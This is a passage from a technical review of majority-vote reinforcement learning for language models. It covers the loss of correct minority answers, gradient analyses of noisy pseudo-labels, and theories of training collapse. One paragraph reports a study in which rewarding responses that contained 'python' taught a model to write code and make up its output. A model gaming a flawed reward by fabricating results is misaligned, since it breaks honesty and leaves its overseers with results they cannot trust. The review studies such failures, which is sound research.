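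A falling flip rate is a sign that a question's answer is becoming fixed, but it falls the same way whether that answer is right or wrong.

To test whether early intervention helps, Lin and colleagues made three changes to training. They reduced rewards while votes were unstable, gave a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skipped most updates on questions that had once been contested but now looked settled. Average pass@1 over the four test sets rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues regard the timing of the gains as causal evidence for the extinction window. But each change alone helped by a similar amount, 1 to 3.5 points, so the benefit may come from weaker updates in general rather than from preserving correct minority answers.

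Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, provide cleaner evidence that right answers disappear. They used an answer key to select 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. The model had already practised the answer format, so better formatting should explain little of any gain. After 200 steps of majority-vote training, pass@1 rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, close to the 50% that sharpening alone would produce, but majority accuracy did not rise.

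The loss showed up when a separate model, trained to grade solutions, picked the best of 32 samples for each problem. Its picks were right 60.3% of the time with samples from the untrained model, but only 52.6% of the time with samples from the trained one. Training had improved single responses but removed right answers that a good selector could have found.

Hwang and Hwang could keep more of those answers alive by adding a bonus for rarity. In a group of *G* responses, an answer that appears *N* times earns an extra *c* log(*G*/*N*). Near lock-in, a typical group of eight has seven matching responses and one different one. The odd one out earns more than the others if

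$$c\log 8 > 1 + c\log\tfrac{8}{7}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{1}{\log 7}\approx 0.514.$$

In their experiments, the bonus did not stop collapse at *c* = 0.45 but did at 0.6, as the formula predicts. At 0.6, pass@32 was 71.0%, compared with 56.1% without the bonus, but pass@1 was only 36.5%. They also prove that, for a single question with independently adjustable answers, a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change their order. Such a bonus can therefore keep a right answer in the minority from disappearing, but cannot move it into first place.

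### How often the majority is wrong

The majority is wrong more often on harder questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an indirect measure of this, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. The last row shows a variant in which a second model writes and runs code to check each response, and responses that pass get extra votes.

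| Accuracy (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 22.3 |
| After majority-vote training | 95.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 47.0 |
| After training with code checks | 95.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 49.0 |

If majority-vote training mostly makes a model settle on its majority answers, the remaining errors suggest that the majority was wrong on roughly 5% of the easiest problems and 53% of the hardest. The figure for the hardest problems is similar to that in Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, where 63% of the initial pseudo-labels were wrong. Accuracy before training doesn't reliably reflect difficulty, because the model scored lower on the easiest problems than on those at level 3. It probably lost many marks on the easiest problems because of formatting.

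More wrong majorities don't always mean more damage, because training can't make a model worse on a question it never answers correctly. For Llama on AIME 2024, Lin and colleagues classed 76.7% of questions as always wrong and only one question (3.3%) as degraded. They argue that the worst case is a model strong enough to produce a convincing wrong answer but too weak to recover from it.

### Scattered errors and shared misconceptions

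A model's responses to a question may go wrong in different ways, or most of them may make the same mistake. The three questions below all have a pass@1 of 20%, but voting affects them very differently.

| Type of question | Right answer | Leading wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Likely result of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 20% | 4% | 76%, at most 4% each | The right answer usually wins and takes over |
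| Close contest | 20% | 25% | 55%, widely spread | The winner changes often at first, and chance can decide |
| Shared misconception | 20% | 75% | 5% | The wrong answer wins almost every vote from the start |

In the close contest, the right answer gets more votes than its main rival in nearly 30% of groups of 32. With the misconception, this practically never happens. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the right answer has probability 1/2 – γ, then the majority of *m* responses is wrong with probability at least

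$$1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

For a right answer with probability 0.3 and 65 votes, that is 99.4%.

A shared misconception also has no extinction window, because the right answer never competes for the majority. Its flip rate is zero from the start, as it is for an easy question the model always gets right. Lin and colleagues' method reduces the reward by 15% when a question has had strong agreement and no serious competing answer, because the model may be stuck on a wrong answer. But it applies the same reduction when the model is right, since the votes look the same in both cases.

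Outside checks can tell them apart, though not always. The code checks in *Tool Verification* helped most on hard problems, adding two points at level 5 of MATH-500 and raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%. Running code catches arithmetic errors well, even very common ones. It is less likely to catch a misreading of the problem if the model that writes the code misreads it too. The smallest checking model, with half a billion parameters, often copied the answer it was supposed to check into a print command, so wrong answers passed the check.

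Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Lin and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Hwang and Hwang all tracked single questions from mathematics tests, and none trained on a set built around popular false beliefs, such as TruthfulQA. The closest substitute is GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports that majority-vote training changed five models' scores on it by between –0.8 and +2.6 points, while the same models gained between 5 and 17 points on MATH-500. However, the models started at 24% to 34% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Their wrong answers may have been mostly guesses, so the result is weak evidence about firmly held misconceptions.

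Misconceptions may be a bigger problem outside mathematics. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, but many factual questions have only a few plausible answers, so wrong answers are more likely to agree. A limited choice of answers can cause problems even in mathematics. With majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH-500, where it had to write out its answer. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, it fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what it would score by picking the same letter every time.

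## Gradient measurements: when wrong majority votes cancel out

A majority vote adds no information about its own question, so sharpening alone could raise pass@1 no higher than the initial majority accuracy. In some runs, pass@1 has risen well above that level. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems, its pass@1 ended more than 20 percentage points above its initial maj@16.

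Formatting probably explains part of this. In another of their experiments, the same model's average response to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072, so the first votes may have missed right answers that the model had not finished writing. But Wilson, Huang and Huang also argue for a more general reason in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up the gradients of many questions, so a wrong pseudo-label does lasting harm only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong pseudo-labels.

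### A question moves with its batch

When a model trains on one question alone, a wrong majority vote reinforces itself. But each training step in Wilson and colleagues' main experiments used 256 questions, which all changed the same parameters.

In a test of eight questions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the output on that question for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share was 0.83% in batches of 64.

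These percentages understate the question's own influence. The measured change grew about a hundredfold when the step grew tenfold, so it is proportional to the square of the shift. A share of 0.38% therefore corresponds to a shift about 6% as large as the whole batch's, which is still small.

In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions that had both right and wrong responses. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions in the batch, which helped about as much as they would have with correct labels.

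### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let *G*<sub>gt</sub> be the update that correct answers would give for a batch and *G*<sub>mv</sub> the update from majority votes on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into a part along the first and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\mathrm{mv}}=(1-\kappa)\,G_{\mathrm{gt}}+E_\perp,\qquad R=\frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\mathrm{gt}}\|},\qquad \cos(G_{\mathrm{mv}},G_{\mathrm{gt}})=\frac{1-\kappa}{\sqrt{(1-\kappa)^2+R^2}}.$$

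The shrinkage, κ, acts like a lower learning rate, so the model moves the right way but more slowly. The misdirection, *R*, turns the update in another direction. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add up. For *B* vectors of typical length *s*, the squared length of the sum is

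$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\big),$$

where ρ̄ is the average alignment between pairs, which for vectors of equal length is their average cosine. If the vectors are unrelated, ρ̄ is zero and the sum grows with the square root of *B*, like the distance covered by a random walk. If they share even a weak common direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to *B*. The shared part takes over at a batch size of about 1/ρ̄. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses the same balance between signal and noise to estimate how large a batch is worth using.

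Suppose every question contributes a ground-truth gradient of length 1, and the gradients of different questions have an average cosine of 0.02. Suppose also that 30% of the majority votes are wrong, and each wrong vote adds an error of length 1 at right angles to the ground-truth update. The table compares errors that are unrelated across questions with errors that are as aligned with each other as the ground-truth gradients are.

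| Questions in the batch | Length of ground-truth update | Length of unrelated errors | Misdirection | Length of aligned errors | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.48 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 39.5 | 8.8 | 0.22 | 13.9 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 148 | 17.5 | 0.12 | 46.8 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 583 | 35.1 | 0.06 | 177 | 0.30 |

Misdirection keeps falling as the batch grows if errors on different questions are unrelated, but it levels off at 0.30 if they are aligned. Wilson and colleagues call this alignment error coherence. They prove that, in general, the level where misdirection stops falling is the product of the fraction of wrong votes, the relative length of their errors, and the square root of the ratio of the two alignments.

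The result does not limit how much the update can shrink. If nearly all the labels are wrong, the update can have no misdirection and still keep almost none of the ground-truth update.

### The comparison on five models

Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and stored a compressed gradient for each response. The update under any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could compare rewards fairly by computing every update from the same responses. They left out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because these have no ground-truth gradient to compare with.

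Two ground-truth updates from different questions are far from parallel, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. So the researchers split the questions into halves many times. They compared the majority-vote update on one half with the ground-truth update on the other (*X*), the ground-truth updates on the two halves (*Y*), and the majority-vote updates on the two halves (*Z*). The ratio *X*/√(*YZ*) removes the noise from the choice of questions and estimates the cosine between the majority-vote and ground-truth updates with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values are 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives a ratio of 1.00.

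| Model | Questions | Two ground-truth updates | Majority vote and ground truth | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

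An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although the true value cannot. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The intervals for the two Llama models are wide enough to allow an angle of about 20 degrees.

The errors matched what the theory requires. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the ground-truth gradients of different questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the majority-vote errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward. In the three models for which this was estimated, a shared direction became dominant at 37 to 66 questions, well below the 256 used in training.

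It is less clear what this shared direction consists of. At the first training step, only 67% of the responses from Qwen3-4B-Base had a readable answer. Responses without one score zero under both rewards, so both push the model to finish with an answer in the required format, whatever the question. The paper's figures suggest that this push contributes to the shared direction. Adding back the 92 omitted questions increased the majority-vote update's component along the ground-truth direction by about a third. Most of that increase presumably came from questions with no right response, where there were no right answers to reward.

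The alignment between ground-truth gradients also dropped sharply at step 10, when most responses had a readable answer, and recovered by step 20, when fewer did. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Comparing both updates with one from a format-only reward would help settle the question, but their comparison of rewards doesn't include a format-only reward.

### Random flips and flips by a shared rule

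In the most informative experiment, Wilson and colleagues kept the number of wrong rewards fixed and changed only which rewards were wrong. They started from ground-truth rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or by response length. The length rule marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right.

Random flips should not turn the update. If each reward flips with probability ε, a reward of *r* becomes, on average,

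$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,(1-r)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it disappears when the program subtracts the average reward. What remains is the ground-truth update multiplied by 1 – 2ε. Flipping 20% of the rewards shrinks the expected update to 60% of its length and leaves its direction alone. The measurements agree:

| Wrong rewards | Noise-corrected cosine, random flips | Noise-corrected cosine, length rule |
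|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | –0.13 |

With about 20% wrong rewards, the length rule turns the update roughly 73 degrees away from the ground-truth direction. At about 30%, the update points slightly backwards. The same contrast appeared on all five models, which is strong evidence that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of an update's direction.

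The length rule is an extreme case, with errors more than five times as aligned as the ground-truth gradients. Other rewards with shared preferences did much less damage. On the same responses, the cosine was 0.98 for a learned reward model and 0.97 for self-certainty after correcting for length, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote. Self-certainty did worse on the two Llama models, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.79. The reward model's errors were even more aligned than those of the length rule, so the damage must also depend on how large the errors are and whether they point away from the ground-truth update or along it.

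A cosine describes one update to a model that has not yet trained. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast over full training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of decimal numbers, and it reached 85.6% accuracy with correct rewards. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered this only to 82.2%. Accepting every response that contained the word "python" lowered it to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the output. Accepting every response that contained "Certainly" lowered it to 64.3%, since a model can write that word and still do the sum.

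But a consistent error did not always do serious harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, learning was mostly just slower, apparently because the model had trouble producing responses of the right length. An error can cause a collapse only if it rewards something the model can easily learn to do.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. They also show that random errors can do harm. In one study they cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and in another, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points. Gradient shrinkage matters if training stops after a fixed number of steps, and the noise can make training unstable.

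Research on image classifiers had already found a similar pattern. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks tolerate even structured errors as long as the correct label remains the most common one. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), accuracy collapsed when a fixed rule changed a large share of the labels to the next class in the list.

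### Wrong majorities repaired on held-out questions

If training on some questions improves answers to others, it should also correct some wrong majority votes on questions outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on 29,000 mathematics problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, with 64 responses to each.

The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these 134 problems and right on the other 68. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66 (19.7%) and wrong on three of the 68 (4.4%), a net gain of ten problems. Only three of the 134 problems closely matched a training problem, and leaving them out made little difference.

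Some majorities change only because the model gives new responses. To estimate how many, the researchers split the trained model's responses into two halves of 32 and compared the votes. Four of 55 wrong majorities became right (7.3%), and ten of 79 right ones became wrong (12.7%). The repair rate of 13 in 66 (19.7%) is nearly three times the 7.3% expected by chance, but with so few problems, the difference is only borderline significant. The overall rise in maj@64 on these problems, from 50.3% to 58.5%, is firmer evidence, with a 95% interval of 3 to 14 points.

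The single-question theory cannot explain such a gain, because the model never trained on these problems. But correct votes on other questions may not have caused it. Better formatting could also change a majority by letting more correct responses finish, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. A training run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the votes.

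### Where ground-truth training pulls ahead

If the two updates agreed perfectly at every step, both kinds of training should lead to much the same model. After 20 steps, they had not. On all of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base improved as follows:

| Measure | Gain from majority-vote training | Gain from ground-truth training |
|---|---|---|
| maj@1 (a single response) | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| maj@64 | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

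Training on majority votes gave about 90% of the single-response gain from training on correct answers, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority votes and to 0.845 with correct answers. This looks more like sharpening than expected from the cosines. With majority votes, the model mostly became better at giving its majority answer on the first try. Only training on correct answers changed many of the majority answers.

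Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow the gap at step 10. That makes sense if 256 questions already cancel most unrelated errors, but it also means that misdirection within single steps does not explain the gap.

Small errors may instead build up from step to step. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the errors at nine successive steps. It averaged 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the ground-truth gradients. The total error grew with the number of steps raised to the power 0.594. When they randomly reversed the direction of each step's error, the exponent was 0.540, so the actual errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

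That difference is small over nine steps but could matter over a long training run. If the cosine stayed at 0.030 between distant steps, the error shared across steps would become the larger part of the total after about 33 steps. After 1,000 steps, the total error would be more than five times as long as in a random walk. Nobody has measured whether the alignment lasts that long, but Ding shows in a simplified model how a bias shared by all questions can grow during training.

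The main training runs used one model and lasted only 26 steps. The gap between majority-vote reward and accuracy had already grown from 9 to 15 percentage points by the end, while it hardly changed in the ground-truth run. Policy entropy also rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse what followed. Collapse on DAPO came hundreds of steps later, so these results do not conflict with it. They mainly help explain why the early gains are so close to those from correct answers.

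### Shared misconceptions and repeated questions

Wilson and colleagues predict that majority votes will fail in two situations. The first is when a misconception affects many questions. If a model forgets to subtract the overlap in one counting problem, the update that favours the wrong answer, 41, over the correct 33 barely matters among 255 unrelated questions. If it makes the same mistake in a hundred counting problems, each wrong vote rewards forgetting the overlap, even though the answers differ. These errors add up in proportion to their number, and a larger batch of similar questions doesn't help.

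Wrong majority votes therefore cancel out unless the same change to the model supports wrong answers to many questions. The mathematics problems in these experiments seem to have produced few errors of that kind, but questions in medicine, law or history might produce more. No one has tested this prediction by training a model on a set of common misconceptions. The closest evidence comes from methods that use prompts or read a model's internal activity instead of reinforcement learning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the label-free methods it tested performed worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth.

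The second situation is repeated training on the same questions. A repeated question with the same wrong vote pushes the model in much the same direction each time, while new questions bring new errors that partly cancel the old ones. Ten passes through 100 questions leave roughly the same relative error as one pass, but 1,000 different questions would reduce it by a factor of about three. A question's own gradient also has more influence in small batches. This may contribute to the loss of right answers that Lin and colleagues observed when they trained models repeatedly on test sets.

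Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide some evidence that persistent errors can reduce accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes with fixed labels, some of which were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to confirmation bias.

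When trained only on wrong labels, the model did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Shrinkage could explain this without any misdirection, since hardly any of the ground-truth signal would be left. The experiment also does not separate the effect of repeating questions from the effect of wrong labels, which would require training on the same proportion of wrong labels with new questions at every step.

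## Why collapse depends on the number of training questions

In experiments by He et al., the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 questions, although it saw each one at least 150 times, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if wrong votes did more harm when questions are repeated, because a large and varied training set would then be the safest choice.

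### Six hundred steps on sets of different sizes

He and colleagues took random subsets of the DAPO problems and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each subset with a majority-vote reward. Every run had 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the runs differed only in how many distinct questions they used. They ran the three smallest subset sizes with three random seeds each.

| Training questions | Times the model saw each question | Outcome |
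|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

With 32 training questions, the vote reward quickly approached 1 while the average reward measured against the correct answers stayed high. With 512, the runs collapsed under every seed. He et al. tested no sizes between 128 and 512, so the threshold for this model and these problems could be anywhere in that range.

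They attribute this to local overfitting. A model that trains on a few dozen questions can memorise an answer to each one through small, specific changes, without changing its general behaviour. A larger set requires changes to many parameters at once, which alter how the model answers everything. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. These figures are presumably averages per token, because if a model goes from giving an answer half the time to giving it every time, the KL divergence over whole responses must be at least log 2, or 0.69.

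The KL figures only weakly support this explanation. A run on 32 questions revisits every question at every step, so its responses could all agree early on, after which the model would change little. The divergence may therefore be small because the responses agreed early, regardless of what kind of change made them agree. He and colleagues also measured the divergence on the training questions, so it provides little evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

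In another comparison, they trained for one pass on each of four sets of mathematics problems. Reward and accuracy clearly diverged on the two largest sets, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on the sets of 8,000 and 17,000. However, one pass through the largest set takes seven times as many steps as one pass through the smallest, so the 600-step experiment is better evidence that size itself matters.

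### Thirty-two questions with wrong majorities

A small set could be stable just because many of its pseudo-labels are right. To test this, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. During training, which used only eight responses per vote, one or two pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps. After step 100, all the pseudo-labels were wrong.

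The vote reward still rose steadily, and the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. So the model could settle on wrong answers to almost every training question without getting worse at other problems.

If training had affected only the answers to those 32 questions, the scores on AIME and AMC would not have changed. Something more general must have improved, possibly how the model formats its answers.

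He and colleagues also trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers. Scores on both AMC and AIME 2024 rose and then held steady, and the researchers conclude that training on a small test set is a safe use of the method.

A small training set may protect a model's other abilities, but it does not protect its answers to the training questions. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, two of five models collapsed during majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, both having started with under 1% accuracy. When the smaller of the two, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, collapsed, almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, its responses came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately would produce this result, since the paper measures accuracy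 on the training questions themselves. The result doesn't show that the model got worse at anything else.

The limit of 512 questions is not general either. The same five models all improved on the 500 problems of MATH-500 in runs of about 600 steps, similar in size and length to the run that collapsed on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues' run on 919 AIME problems was also stable. The MATH-500 runs used easier problems, instruction-tuned models and a lower learning rate. Any explanation of the threshold therefore has to account for why it varies between training setups.

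### A parameter that all questions share

Ding proposes a different explanation, in which the threshold depends on how undecided the model is at the start. Some changes to a network shift its answers to all questions in the same direction, such as toward a particular number or toward short answers. Every question contributes to these shared changes, whereas the parameters specific to one question are trained only by that question. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle on a separate answer to each, so a shared preference has more time to grow. If it grows enough, the model gives the same answer to every question.

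The closest earlier work concerns training with correct answers. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse how an update on one question changes the answers to a related one. In a small experiment, they trained only on Persian cats, and accuracy on Siamese cats fell. It fell faster when the two breeds were more strongly linked. Their analysis covers a single update and a pair of questions, so it doesn't give a critical number of training questions.

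Ding's model has *N* questions with two possible answers each, A and B. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be the log-odds of answer A on question *i*. It is positive if the language model leans towards A, negative if it leans towards B, and zero if it is undecided. Ding splits it into two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter *u<sub>i</sub>* affects only question *i*, while *v* affects all of them. The coupling λ sets how strongly *v* moves each answer.

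With three responses per vote, the average push on a question's log-odds is the two-answer drift from the single-question theory, *F*(*z*) = *p*(1 – *p*)(2*p* – 1), which favours whichever answer leads. Each training step averages the pushes from a batch of questions. Any one question is in only some of the batches, so its own parameter moves by an average of η*F*(*z<sub>i</sub>*)/*N* per step, where η is the learning rate. The shared parameter receives pushes from every question in every batch, so its movement depends on the average push, ⟨*F*⟩, and is not divided by *N*. Together, the two movements change the log-odds at the rate

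$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

The coupling λ is squared because it affects both how strongly the questions push *v* and how strongly *v* then moves the answers. Suppose λ is 0.1 and all questions lean equally towards A. The two terms are then equal with 100 questions, but with 1,000 the shared term is ten times as large as the other.

### When a small common shift grows

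In practice, different questions lean towards different answers. If half lean towards A by an amount *a* and half lean towards B by the same amount, their effects on *v* cancel. Unrelated errors cancel similarly in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

The cancellation is not exact, because the votes are noisy. Suppose chance moves *v* a little and raises every question's log-odds by a small amount *w*. The questions leaning towards A now lean by *a* + *w*, and those leaning towards B lean by *a* – *w*. The average push becomes

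$$\langle F\rangle = \tfrac12\big[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\big]\approx F'(a)\,w.$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, the first group pushes with a strength of 0.067 and the second with 0.047, so the shift towards A grows. With *a* = 2, the strengths are 0.076 and 0.084, so the shift shrinks. This is because *F* is small for undecided questions, peaks at a log-odds of log(2 + √3), or about 1.32, and then falls. At the peak, the leading answer has a share of 79%. Questions where its share is smaller amplify a common shift, while those where it is larger damp it.

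### The critical number of questions

The amplification is temporary, because each question also moves towards certainty by itself. Its lean *a* grows at the rate η*F*(*a*)/*N*, and the common shift grows at the rate ηλ²*F*′(*a*)*w*. Dividing the second rate by the first removes both the time and the learning rate:

$$\frac{d\log w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Adding this up from the initial lean *a*<sub>0</sub> to the point where amplification stops gives the total growth of the shift on a log scale, which Ding calls the amplification:

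$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N\,G, \qquad G = \log\frac{F^{*}}{F(a_0)}.$$

*F*\* is the maximum of *F*, about 0.096. If the initial shift has size δ, it ends up with size δe<sup>Λ</sup>. The model collapses if this is large enough to overturn the answers that lean the other way, which happens when δe<sup>Λ</sup> is around 1. The critical number of questions is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}.$$

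A larger batch reduces the noise that produces δ, but δ enters only through its logarithm, so batch size has little effect. The coupling and the initial lean matter much more.

In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at an amplification of about 2.6. The table lists the critical number for several starting points, calculated from that value.

| Initial log-odds of the leading answer | Initial share | Critical number, λ = 0.05 | Critical number, λ = 0.1 | Critical number, λ = 0.2 |
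|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 764 | 191 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2,020 | 506 | 126 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 18,100 | 4,530 | 1,130 |
| 1.32 or more | 79% or more | None | None | None |

With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number is about 500 questions at an initial log-odds of 0.5, and about 4,500 at 1. The first figure is close to the size at which the DAPO runs began to collapse, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 for the simulations and nobody has measured it in a language model. Halving the coupling quadruples every critical number.

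The ratio of the critical numbers in two rows does not depend on the coupling, so it is a better prediction to test. Raising the leading answer's initial share from 62% to 73% should make the critical number about nine times as large. This could explain why training on 500 MATH problems was harmless and training on 512 DAPO problems was not, if the leading answer started with a larger share on the MATH problems.

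### What the simulations confirm

Ding simulated the model with actual random samples, votes and batches. The simulated questions leaned equally in both directions, and the initial majority was right on 80% of them. With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial log-odds of 0.5, half the runs collapsed when the training set had about 536 questions. The chance of collapse rose from zero to one as the number of questions grew three- or fourfold. In collapsed runs, the vote reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question ended with the same answer.

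Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number of questions from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. Across all the couplings and starting points, the critical amplification stayed between 2.1 and 3.6. When all questions started above the 79% level, none of them switched answers, even in runs ten times as long. But runs still collapsed at about 14,700 questions when only 30% of the questions were undecided and the rest had a leading share of 88%.

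Increasing the number of responses per vote from three to 16 raised the critical number from about 550 to 1,560. On the full DAPO set, however, He et al. found that more responses made collapse come sooner. Both results can be true because, in Ding's equations, larger votes also push undecided questions harder, so a set far above the critical number can collapse faster.

The simulations also include a kind of coupling between questions that protects against collapse. Training on one question can strengthen the model's existing preferences on others, whatever those preferences are, as happens when a network generalises. Questions then settle faster, so the shared shift has less time to grow. With enough of this coupling, no simulated run collapsed with up to 32,768 questions.

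These results show that the approximations in the derivation are sound. They are not evidence about language models, because the simulated questions were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

A harder test used a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind language models. The task was to tell whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly with correct answers, until it was right 82% to 92% of the time, and then with majority votes.

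The ordinary version of the network collapsed in 190 of 252 runs. As expected, collapse was more common with more training questions. In one setting, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which made the network's answers more random, also led to more collapses.

To remove the shared direction, Ding had the network score each input twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and used the difference between the scores. Any change that raises every input's score by the same amount then cancels out. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable constant to every score. At the weakest setting, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and at the two stronger settings, 335 of 336 collapsed.

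The restoration is convincing because the added constant changes almost nothing except the shared coupling. The removal is less convincing because it changes more than that. Swapping the two halves always reverses the correct answer, and the network without the shared coupling has this rule built in. It also had roughly three to nine times as much protective coupling as the ordinary network, which could explain part of its stability. In the restoration, even the weakest added coupling was over 30 times as strong as the coupling in the main simulations, measured relative to a question's own parameters. The experiment shows that a strong shared direction can cause collapse, but a language model may not have one that strong.

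### Forecasts that did no better than a constant guess

If the theory is right, measurements made before training should predict which runs collapse. Ding measured how strongly updating the initial network on one question changed its answers to others, and used this kernel to forecast the chance of collapse for 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size. The forecast and the outcome were on the same side of 50% in 71% of cases, slightly below the 73% that would have come from always predicting collapse.

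The forecasts did contain some information. When one run collapsed and another did not, the collapsed run had the higher forecast about 87% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from the low forecasts for networks without a shared direction, which were safe from collapse. Among the ordinary networks, always predicting collapse did clearly better than the forecasts.

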